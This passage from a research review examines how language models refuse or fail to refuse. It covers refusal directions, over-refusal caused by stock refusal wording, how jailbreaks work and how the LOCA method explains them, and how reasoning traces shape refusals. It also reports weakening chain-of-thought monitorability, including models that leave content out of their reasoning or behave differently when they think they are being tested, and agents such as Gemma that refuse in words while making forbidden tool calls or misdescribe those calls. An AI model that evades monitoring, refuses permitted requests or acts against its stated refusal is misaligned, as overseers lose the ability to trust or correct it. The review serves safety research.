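| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 points |

In Llama, refusals of harmful requests have much more in common across tasks than over-refusals do. In Qwen and Gemma, harmful-request refusals have only slightly more in common than over-refusals, so the claim that over-refusals depend on the task is well supported only for Llama.

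Part of the difference could also come from sampling error. Llama over-refused only 13 sentiment requests and 18 translation requests, and their activations were close to those for similar requests it answered. When two averages are close together, a small error in either can greatly change the direction between them.

An intervention gives further support. Removing the usual refusal direction from Llama lowered refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%, and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. Adjusting the activations separately for each task was more selective. It eliminated over-refusals in the test, but the model then refused only 30% of harmful requests, less than half the original rate.

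Maskey and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests. It was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer, but they warn that the two groups of requests came from different datasets and were worded differently. The probe may have detected the wording of the requests rather than two kinds of refusal.

### How refusal wording can cause false refusals

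Training may be one source of refusals without a harm signal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim divided typical safety-training replies into a stock refusal, such as an apology, and the reasons for declining. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety replies. They tested the models on harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon.

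| Safety replies used in training | Harmless requests answered, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless requests answered, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal followed by reasons | 39% | 49% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 56% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% |
| Reasons that name the harmful action | 80% | 83% |

The models trained on reasons alone still declined nearly all harmful requests. On one of the two harmful test sets, the share that Llama answered rose from 2% to 6%, and the share that Mistral answered rose from zero to 6%. Removing the stock refusals greatly reduced over-refusal but made the models slightly less safe.

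The wording of the stock refusal was only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim began each explanation with "Thank you for asking!" instead, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless requests. With 15 differently worded refusals, it answered 55%. A fixed opening seems to lead the model to link superficial features of a request to a standard reply, even when the opening isn't a refusal.

They tested this link by adding stock refusals only to training examples that contained one of five words, such as "drug" or "shoot". Llama then answered fewer harmless requests containing that word. For "shoot", the share it answered fell from 88% to 72%, but stayed at 88% or above when the refusals were paired with a different word. The effect was less specific for "money", where the share fell from 60% to 36% when the refusals were paired with "money" and to 42% when they were paired with any of the other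 words.

This could explain how a model learns to refuse a request that it represents as harmless, because a word can become associated with the opening of a refusal without the model treating the whole request as harmful. It would also fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that replacing a single word can prevent an over-refusal. But Kim and Kim did not measure the harm signal in their models, so some of the false refusals may have occurred because the models mistook harmless requests for harmful ones.

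The table sets out the explanations that the evidence supports for each of the four outcomes.

| Outcome | Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmful request | The model registers harm, and a refusal signal forms | Zhao and colleagues found both signals in refused harmful requests and caused refusals by adding either direction |
| Harmful compliance | Missed harm | Chua and colleagues found little harm signal under code obfuscation; Ball and colleagues found that many jailbreaks weaken it |
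| Harmful compliance | Missing link | Zhao and colleagues found it in plain requests, and Chua and colleagues under persona framing in Llama |
| Harmful compliance | Blocked refusal | Zhong and Li produced it by steering; evidence from ordinary jailbreaks is weak |
| Over-refusal | The model registers harm by mistake | Chen and Lindsey traced one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Over-refusal | A refusal signal forms without a harm signal | Zhao and colleagues found this pattern; stock refusals in training are a possible cause |
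| Ordinary answer | Neither signal forms | Zhao and colleagues found that these requests form a separate cluster at both tokens |

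## Explaining one particular failure to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request, an auditor needs to know what went wrong in that case and can't learn this from averages over many requests. Kumar and Ahuja distinguish global explanations, which cover all jailbreaks, from local ones, which cover just one. A global explanation would be enough if every jailbreak worked the same way.

### One cause or many

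Ball and colleagues think that jailbreaks have something in common. Their jailbreak vector for one type of jailbreak also stopped other types, and the vectors pointed in similar directions even when the jailbreaks were unrelated in meaning.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether the jailbreak would work. On new prompts made with familiar methods, the probes were at least 70% accurate in all five models and over 80% accurate in three. For each of the ten most successful methods, they also trained probes without that method's prompts and then tested them on those prompts. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing.

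These results conflict less than they seem to. Some methods worked far more often than others, so a probe could do well on familiar methods just by recognising which one a prompt used, and that wouldn't help with a new method. The two studies also tested different things. Ball and colleagues looked for an intervention that stops jailbreaks, and one intervention can stop jailbreaks that work for different reasons.

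*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that there is a single cause. The correlation between how much a jailbreak suppressed safety features and its success was −0.13, too small to distinguish from chance. If jailbreaks worked by turning those features off, more suppression should have led to more success. Success was more closely related to changes in the paths of influence between features, with a correlation of 0.46. The reported statistics imply a sample of only about 30, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of suppression.

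A single jailbreak can have several causes that depend on each other. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided roleplay jailbreaks into three parts and tested all eight combinations, including the plain request. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when the others were present. In such cases, it may not make sense to attribute the model's answer to any one part.

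### How LOCA builds an explanation

Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, explains one jailbreak at a time. It starts with a plain request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered, and addresses why the model responded differently to the two. It then searches for a small set of changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak prompt that would make the model refuse.

1. **Match the tokens.** The jailbreak is usually longer than the plain request, so LOCA repeats tokens from the plain request until the lengths agree, or skips some if the plain request is longer. The fixed markers after the request match one to one.
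2. **Measure the difference.** LOCA compares the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to each prompt.
3. **Rank the possible changes.** Each change affects one feature at one token, and sets that feature to its level at the matching token of the plain request. LOCA estimates how far each change would move the jailbreak's probabilities towards those of the refused request.
4. **Make the best change and recompute.** LOCA runs the model with that change in place, then ranks the remaining changes again.
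5. **Stop when refusal returns.** The changes made so far are the explanation.

The measure in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) × log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*))

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability of token *t* after the refused request, *q*(*t*) is its probability after the jailbreak, and the sum covers every possible token. *D* is zero when *p* and *q* are the same. Suppose there are only two tokens, "I" and "Sure", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after the refused request and 0.1 and 0.9 after the jailbreak. *D* is then about 1.76. If a change makes the two tokens equally likely after the jailbreak, *D* falls to about 0.37.

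Calculating *D* for every feature at every token would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each change:

estimated change in *D* = (∇*D* · *v*) × ((*x*<sub>plain</sub> − *x*<sub>jailbreak</sub>) · *v*)

The first part is the rate at which *D* changes as feature *v* increases, and the second is the difference in *v* between the two matched tokens. If *D* falls by 0.5 for each unit of *v*, and the plain request has 2 more units of it, the estimated change in *D* is −1.

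Recomputing matters because one change can make another redundant. In this invented example, *D* starts at 5, and changes A and B both strengthen the same harm signal:

| Change | Estimated effect at the start | Estimated effect after making change A |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | Already made |
| B | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| C | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A method that ranks the changes only once would choose A and B, which lowers *D* to 1.8. LOCA would choose A and C, which lowers it to 0.5. Kumar and Ahuja tested a version of LOCA on Gemma 2 2B that ranked the changes only once, and it did worse than the full method on every measure.

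### How many changes it took

Kumar and Ahuja used the 10,800 prompts that Kirch and colleagues had built with their 35 methods. They set aside a fifth for testing and kept only the cases in which a model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. This left 225 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 222 to 438 for the other models. Methods that work well on a model supply more of its pairs, so the averages mostly describe the most successful methods.

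| Model | Layers where LOCA restored refusal | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Around layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Around layer 10 | 12 |

Two earlier methods often failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. Both average their estimates over all the tokens and rank the changes only once. However, they were designed to find features that affect refusal in general, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to explain single cases. The comparison shows that LOCA is better at explaining single cases, but the earlier methods may still be good at their original task.

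In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request. In the middle layers, it more often changed punctuation and the fixed markers after the request. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is clearest at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt.

### Two explanations of one answer

Kumar and Ahuja examined a case in which a jailbreak got Llama to answer a request about obtaining weapons illegally. Two changes in a middle layer restored refusal: strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests, and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for computer code. They conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a harm-related signal and made the request seem more like an ordinary programming question.

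In an early layer, LOCA needed five changes to restore refusal. The first four weakened features that respond to generic or harmless text. The fifth strengthened a feature that responds to harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely, yet the model refused only after this change. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misunderstood what that feature represents.

The two explanations may describe different stages of one process. If so, making the five early changes should also bring the two middle-layer features back towards their levels in the refused request. Kumar and Ahuja don't report checking this.

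The early explanation is less reliable. LOCA's estimates were least accurate in the earliest layer tested, and the feature labels give little support to Kumar and Ahuja's interpretation. For example, the first feature responds to generic text with no clear pattern, but because it appeared at a word about making up information, they suggest that the model considered making up information harmless.

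Other research suggests caution about feature labels. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) asked people which kinds of harm various Llama features represented. Their answers matched the kinds of request that activated the features only 13% of the time. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. LOCA might therefore explain the same jailbreak differently if it used another dictionary of features.

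### What restores a refusal and what removed it

LOCA finds changes that would have made the model refuse, but these may not be the changes that stopped it from refusing. Suppose a model refuses when its harm signal exceeds its harmless-topic signal by more than 2:

| Case | Harm signal | Harmless-topic signal | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 2 | 1 | Answers |
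| Jailbreak with its harm signal restored | 5 | 2 | 3 | Refuses |
| Jailbreak with its harmless-topic signal restored | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refuses |
| Plain request with only the harm signal changed | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refuses |
| Plain request with only the harmless-topic signal changed | 5 | 2 | 3 | Refuses |

Restoring either signal brings the refusal back, so the jailbreak had to change both to work. LOCA would stop after restoring one signal, and its explanation would leave out the other.

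Researchers could check for this by making the same changes in reverse, giving the plain request the jailbreak's levels of the chosen features. If the model still refused, the explanation would be incomplete. Kumar and Ahuja report only the changes that restore refusal. LOCA also chooses changes one at a time, so it may miss a smaller set, or an equally small set of different features.

LOCA has an advantage over steering. It sets each feature to a level that occurred in the refused request, so it can't restore refusal by pushing a feature beyond that level. This should help it find real differences between the two prompts, as Lipton's account of contrastive explanation requires.

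But the choice of matching token seems to make little difference. When Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens of the two requests at random, LOCA worked about as well. They suggest that most tokens in a plain harmful request carry similar safety information. If so, LOCA may correctly identify a missing signal, but we shouldn't give much weight to which word it was missing from. This problem doesn't affect the fixed markers, which always matched one to one.

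The first token is also an imperfect sign of refusal. In 10% of the Llama pairs that Kumar and Ahuja checked, and 5.5% of the Gemma 2 pairs, the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word. In one case, the model declined and then answered anyway. LOCA has almost nothing to correct in these pairs because the first-token probabilities are already similar, and the pairs already count as refusals by its measure of success.

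Kumar and Ahuja also checked the full replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA again did better than the earlier methods. But they made all 20 changes before generating these replies. So six to eight changes, on average, were needed to restore the first word of a refusal, and a complete refusal may take more.

### Backup features and overdetermination

A model may also have backup mechanisms that take over when part of its refusal mechanism fails. Prakash and colleagues looked for features that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B needed to refuse 861 harmful requests. Removing the features they found stopped about 600 of Llama's refusals and 280 of Gemma's.

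Of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma had been inactive when the model refused. Removing them still mattered, even though removing an inactive feature should have no effect. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, they stopped just 372 refusals in Llama and 103 in Gemma. They conclude that removing the active features had switched on inactive ones, which then kept the model refusing.

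The evidence that these dormant features are backups for refusal is stronger in Gemma than in Llama. When Prakash and colleagues boosted the features on harmless requests, Gemma produced text calling meditation harmful and, with a stronger boost, refused to discuss it. Llama only produced broken sentences containing the word "no". Most of Llama's dormant features also became active at a marker that comes before any of the user's text. Activations there can't contain information about the request, so the features may have been reacting to the ablation itself.

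Ablation can miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same outcome. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either would have broken the bottle, the outcome is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock hits first, it preempts Billy's. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so an ablation test would wrongly suggest that her throw wasn't a cause.

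Dormant features are a case of preemption. Researchers can find them by removing the active features and seeing which others switch on. Overdetermination is harder to detect because both causes are already active and removing either one alone changes nothing, so researchers have to remove them together. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed example in a large language model, and noted that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each makes some measurable difference. Backups may not hide a cause completely either. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites a study in which they made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

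If either of two signals were enough to cause a refusal, a jailbreak would have to suppress both, but restoring just one would make the model refuse again. A full explanation of the harmful answer would include both signals, while LOCA's would need only one. Some of LOCA's explanations may therefore be short because the model has several ways to refuse.

### Why a few changes were enough

LOCA's results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that refusals were hard to restore. In the same Llama model, copying all the activations for one token rarely restored a refusal, whereas LOCA usually succeeded with six to eight changes to single features. But the two experiments differ in several ways:

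| | LOCA | Liu and colleagues' main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that the model answered | A jailbreak containing a harmful request | A harmless question with two options |
| What the researchers changed | One feature at one token, repeatedly | All activations at one to four tokens |
| Choice of tokens | Anywhere in the prompt, chosen for each case | The last few tokens, the same in every case |
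| Evidence of refusal | The first token of the reply | Refusal wording in the reply |

The task probably explains much of the difference. A jailbreak still contains a harmful request, and the model often detects some of the harm, so a small change may be enough to make it refuse. A harmless question contains nothing to refuse, so the copied activations have to cause the refusal on their own.

Chowdhury and colleagues provide some support for this. They restored refusal on roleplay jailbreaks by changing activations only at the fixed markers that open the model's turn, which include the tokens that mattered most in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A change limited to those markers can therefore work when the prompt contains a harmful request. But they also used a separate set of requests to choose the layer and strength of the change, which may have made it more effective.

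The choice of tokens matters too. The few features in a LOCA explanation can be spread across the prompt. In the weapons case, the five early changes were at five different tokens, while Liu and colleagues restored most refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B by copying three tokens. LOCA also searches for the best changes in each case, so we expect it to need fewer changes than a method that changes the same tokens every time.

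The two studies may have found opposite patterns across layers because they measured success differently. LOCA generally needed fewer changes in later layers, where a change can affect the first token more directly. Liu and colleagues looked for refusal wording in the reply, which was harder to restore by changing those layers.

Researchers could test these explanations by running LOCA on Liu and colleagues' paired prompts and checking the full reply after each change. If LOCA needed only a few changes to restore the first word of a refusal but many more to restore the complete refusal, much of the disagreement would come from how success was measured. If it needed many changes even for the first word, the more likely explanation would be that a harmless question contains nothing for the model to refuse.

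## What a model's own reasoning and stated reasons reveal

LOCA requires access to a model's activations. Models often explain themselves in text, which is easier to get, but they explain their refusals much more than their decisions to answer. OpenAI's o3, for example, discussed policy in its written reasoning before refusing the plain request about pyrotechnics, but not before answering the technical version.

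When a model's written reasoning doesn't show why it answered a request, the model may have missed the harm, recognized the harm without connecting it to refusal, or had a refusal blocked. The reasoning could look the same in all three cases. Refusals may therefore seem easier to explain than answers just because they come with more stated reasons, which help only if they are the real ones.

### The reasons that models give

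Li and colleagues recorded the reason given in each reply that did not do the harmful task. In 70% of these replies, the model said the request was harmful, illegal or wrong. In 23% it gave no reason, in 6% it cited its own rules and in 1% it said it was unable to help. A judge model assigned these labels and agreed with human labels on 72 of 77 replies. The study recorded reasons only for refusals, so it can't show how often models explain why they answered a request.

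The reasons varied more by model than the overall figures suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Three older models usually gave no reason: GPT-4o in 92% of refusals, Llama 3.1 8B in 77% and Llama 3.1 70B in 68%. When Qwen3 32B reasoned before replying, the share of its refusals that gave no reason fell from 18% to 9%, but Li and colleagues found no consistent effect across models.

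A refusal has a cause even when the model doesn't explain it. Llama 3.1 8B complied with fewer of the requests than any other model in the study, but it rarely said why it refused. The wording of refusals can also change while models continue to refuse. In early 2024, new models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%.

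People give reasons for refusing partly to manage how the other person will react. Li and colleagues classify models' reasons by where they place responsibility. Citing guidelines attributes the refusal to the developer, while calling the request unethical presents the judgement as the model's own and blames the request. Both reasons may be true of the same refusal. The request's harmfulness explains why the model refused it rather than a harmless request, and the developer's policy may explain why this model refused when one trained differently would have answered.

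### Whether the stated reason is the real one

In some of the experiments in earlier sections, models refused but gave the wrong reason. For example, Gemma 2 9B would have refused harmful requests anyway, but Joad and colleagues' direction for incomplete requests led it to call them unclear.

A model's description of its own behaviour can be wrong too. Arditi and colleagues observed that a model whose refusal they had disabled still generated text saying that it would refuse.

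Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons more directly. The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. The test had four steps:

1. The model chose an answer, then named a rival it had ruled out and a fact missing from the rival's profile.
2. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact to the profile and asked the question again.
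3. As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length instead.
4. Rastogi also tried both sentences in the profile of an option that the model had not mentioned.

In one case, the reason Llama 3.1 8B gave for its choice had affected that choice. The question was which of two films had the director who died later. The model ruled out a 1921 film, giving as its reason that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to that profile giving a year of death, the model switched to the 1921 film and cited the new sentence. It kept its original choice when the added sentence was irrelevant, or when either sentence was added to the other film's profile.

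The results were mixed. The main test used three models and four options per question. When only one of the two added sentences made a model switch to the rival, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence (interval 1.5 to 8.3). But the difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the original models had six options. It was also weaker when the two sentences read about equally naturally.

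The strongest result came from an irrelevant sentence that did not address the model's stated reason. With six options, the model switched more often when this sentence was in the profile of the rival it had named than when it was in the profile of an option it had not mentioned. A model's explanation may therefore correctly identify an option it could easily have chosen, but be less reliable about why it didn't. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing.

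These figures don't measure how often the stated reasons for safety refusals are real, because choosing between quiz answers is a different task and may rely on different mechanisms. The method is easier to apply to refusals. A researcher could change whatever a refusal cites as harmful, leave the rest of the request alone, and compare the result with that of an unrelated change of the same size. Chen and Lindsey came close with the spelled-out request about a bomb. After they made the request harmless, Claude 3.5 Haiku still refused as if the user had asked about creating explosives. The stated reason failed the test, but this was one case with unusual spelling.

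The method has limits even for refusals. If the stated reason is the model's guidelines, a researcher can't remove them by editing the request, because the model learned them in training. The method is even less useful for most answers, which include no stated reason for the researcher to change.

### Holding the reasoning fixed

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, before they reply. The trace may contain a reason even when the reply doesn't. Researchers can also test whether the reasoning affects the outcome by keeping part of the trace and having the model write the rest again.

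Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, did this with four open models. Three are distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating text from a larger model: DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained partly with reinforcement learning, and its safety training explicitly taught it to reason about policy.

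The test used 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and others borderline. For each request, the model wrote five traces, and then five replies from each trace. A judge scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full and specific answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the standard deviation of the scores across all 25 replies to a request with the average standard deviation among replies that followed the same trace.

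In this invented example, a model answers 10 times out of 25 in both cases:

| | Answers from each of the five traces | Spread across all replies | Average spread within a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace settles the outcome | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 | 0.49 | 0 |
| The trace makes no difference | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In real samples, even if the trace made no difference, the average spread within a trace would usually be a little lower than the spread across all 25 replies, at about 0.42 in this example, because a set of five replies tends to vary less than a set of 25.

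In all four models, fixing the reasoning trace substantially reduced the spread. For some requests it fell from about 0.5 to almost zero, a far larger drop than chance would produce. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average spread within a trace was 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused. The prompt was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the words the model happened to generate while reasoning.

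The model refused other requests every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether the model decided to refuse these before it began to reason or reached the same conclusion in every trace.

### What one sentence can settle

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for where in the trace the outcome became settled. They kept the first sentence and had the model write everything after it ten times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. They report results in each of two models for 32 requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on the trace.

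In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first few sentences of reasoning usually settled the outcome, and often the first sentence alone did. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became more certain gradually as the model reasoned.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also made R1-Distill-Llama-8B begin its reasoning about one harmful request with each of five opening sentences, all of which restated the request in similar words. The table shows the average score over 15 replies, and the scores when R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began with the same sentences.

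| Opening sentence | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Sentence C led to a refusal every time in the Llama-based model, while sentence B consistently led to an answer. Neither sentence gives a reason that would explain the difference. The trace can therefore cause the outcome even when the reasons written in it do not cause it.

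The pattern largely carried over to the Qwen-based model, although sentence E had a much less consistent effect there. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the models inherited the same links between opening sentences and outcomes from it, though they did not test R1 itself. They also suggest that imitation may teach a model to write text that looks like deliberation but involves little of it. That could explain why GPT-OSS-20B behaved differently, but it is also more than twice the size of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

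### More than one place to decide

A model that replies without reasoning first has to begin with either a refusal or an answer, so researchers often treat the end of the prompt as its decision point. But the opening words don't always determine whether it refuses, since Kazei's steered model often opened like a refusal and then answered. A reasoning model can decide to refuse before it starts to reason, at any sentence of the trace, or when it begins the reply.

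R1-Distill-Llama-8B still roughly has a single decision point on the requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, but that point has moved into the reasoning trace. This description fits GPT-OSS-20B less well. Suppose its chance of refusing a request rises from 50% to 60%, then 75%, then 95% as it reasons. We could cite the sentence that raised the chance most, but earlier sentences also contributed, and the model didn't go from undecided to decided at any single moment.

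If every reply to these requests counts as either a refusal or an answer, a sentence that raises the chance of refusal by 20 percentage points lowers the chance of an answer by the same amount, so the explanations of refusing and answering are symmetric. The refusals and answers are also much better matched than a jailbreak and a plain request would be, because they come from the same model and prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests that the model refused roughly a quarter to three-quarters of the time, so neither outcome was clearly the default. The symmetry may not hold for a request that the model almost always refuses.

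The written reasoning may also affect refusal by a different route from the one researchers usually study. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found that the MLP blocks contributed to refusal mainly after the reasoning had ended. The reasoning could still influence the outcome through its text, which the model processes when it starts to reply.

### A refusal direction in a model that reasons

Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for refusal directions in the four models. For each model, they took the average activations for requests it consistently refused and subtracted the average for requests it consistently answered. They did this once using the tokens at the end of the prompt and once using all the tokens in the trace.

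Removing a direction made all four models give more harmful answers, but less reliably than in the models that Arditi and colleagues had studied. It also damaged the models more, typically lowering their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original level. The two studies used different models and requests, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences. The results fit the finding in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that removing an average refusal direction from GPT-OSS-20B rarely produced a coherent answer.

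In one example, before removal, GPT-OSS-20B cited its policy on a harmful request, concluded that it must refuse, and did so. After removal, its trace included speculation that the user might be a scientist, and the model answered. That speculation was at best an incomplete reason for the harmful answer. The charitable reading may have helped to produce it, but the difference between the two runs was the researchers' intervention, which did not appear in the trace.

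Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models trained further on harmless tasks, such as mathematics, began to rationalise complying with harmful requests in their traces. Someone who read only those traces might attribute the compliance to the wording of the request and overlook the training.

### Reasoning that reveals less

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described written reasoning as a unique opportunity for safety, because people can check it for an intention to misbehave. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) gives two reasons from their work why such reasoning might be informative. The model may need to write it out to solve the task, or may tend to write it out even when it doesn't need to.

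Whether a model's written reasoning shows why it refused depends mostly on the model's tendency to write its reasons down. Models without written reasoning refuse harmful requests from the first word of the response, so a model can usually decide to refuse without writing anything first. When a reasoning model does discuss the harm, the discussion may affect what it does, but the model doesn't need to include it.

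The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that newer models need written reasoning less and can control it better. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

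A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI explicitly told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

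This change is recent. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that the leading models had little control over their written reasoning. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had identified several causes of the decline in monitorability. Models that predict text better after pretraining can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain design changes. draganover's forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence for the link with pretraining.

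OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can each increase a model's control over its reasoning. One model became more controllable after learning from the traces of a more controllable model. Such training could also pass on habits that affect what a trace reveals, just as R1's two distilled models seem to have inherited the effects of particular opening sentences. OpenAI measured models' ability without written reasoning and their control over written reasoning. It describes both measures as imperfect guides to how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

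If a model answers a harmful request and its trace never mentions the harm, these studies weaken the case for concluding that the model missed it. The more reasoning a model can do without writing it down, the weaker that case is. But the studies did not measure refusals, so they don't show that models hide their reasons for giving harmful answers.

The reasons a model gives for refusing may also depend on whether it treats the request as a test. In 96% of runs of one AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored. If a model refuses during a test and cites only the harm, its belief that it was being tested might also have contributed, and it might answer the same request outside a test.

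Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its reply. They measure this by mutual information:

*I* = *H*(reply) − *H*(reply given the reasoning)

*H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. If a model refuses a request half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the trace always shows whether the model will refuse, no uncertainty remains, and *I* is 1 bit. The training improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. In other models, it made unsafe replies easier to predict from the reasoning.

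However, text can predict a reply without explaining it. Some of the opening sentences in R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning almost perfectly predicted whether the model would refuse, so they would score well on this measure, but they did not show why it refused or complied.

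## Refusing in words and refusing to act

A model that gives the wrong reason for refusing has still refused. But a model that says it refuses may not have done so if a developer has given it tools, such as functions for searching patient records or transferring money. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the function and fills in its settings, and separate software runs the function. People call a model that works this way an agent. The harm would come from the tool call, and an agent could decline in words and still make the call.

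Models can break rules far more often when they have tools than when they can only write text. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) tested two models on rules for financial transactions. Both followed the rules perfectly when limited to text, but violation rates reached 85% when they had tools and the same rules.

### Refused in chat, attempted with tools

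In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to tool use. They wrote 384 matched sets of harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set had one version for ordinary chat, one for a model with tools, and one with tools and added pressure. A program checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health information.

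| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused about the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen then made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often. Command R's figure is low mostly because it rarely used tools. It made a call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

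Pressure mattered less than the tools did. It raised the rate to 66% in Qwen and 35% in Mistral, but did not raise it in the other three models. Safety reminders lowered the rate in all five models, to 3% in Gemma but only to 39% in Qwen.

The versions with tools also named particular tools, so the wording of the request changed as well as what the model could do. The models only wrote the tool calls, and no software ran them.

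### Saying no while making the call

These figures compare replies to different prompts, but a model can also contradict itself within one turn. Gupta and colleagues give two examples from Gemma 3 27B. In one, a user asked it to pull up a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. Gemma refused, cited privacy rules and asked for the patient's ID. According to the log, Gemma also made a call for the record in the same turn, including protected health information, with an ID the user had not given.

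In the other example, a user claiming to be a company's general counsel asked for a restricted legal file. Gemma wrote that it had only simulated the tool call and would not execute it, but the log contains the call. Gemma had offered to show how it would use the tool, so it may have written the call as an example. That would make the reply less contradictory but no safer, because software that runs every correctly written call would also run an example.

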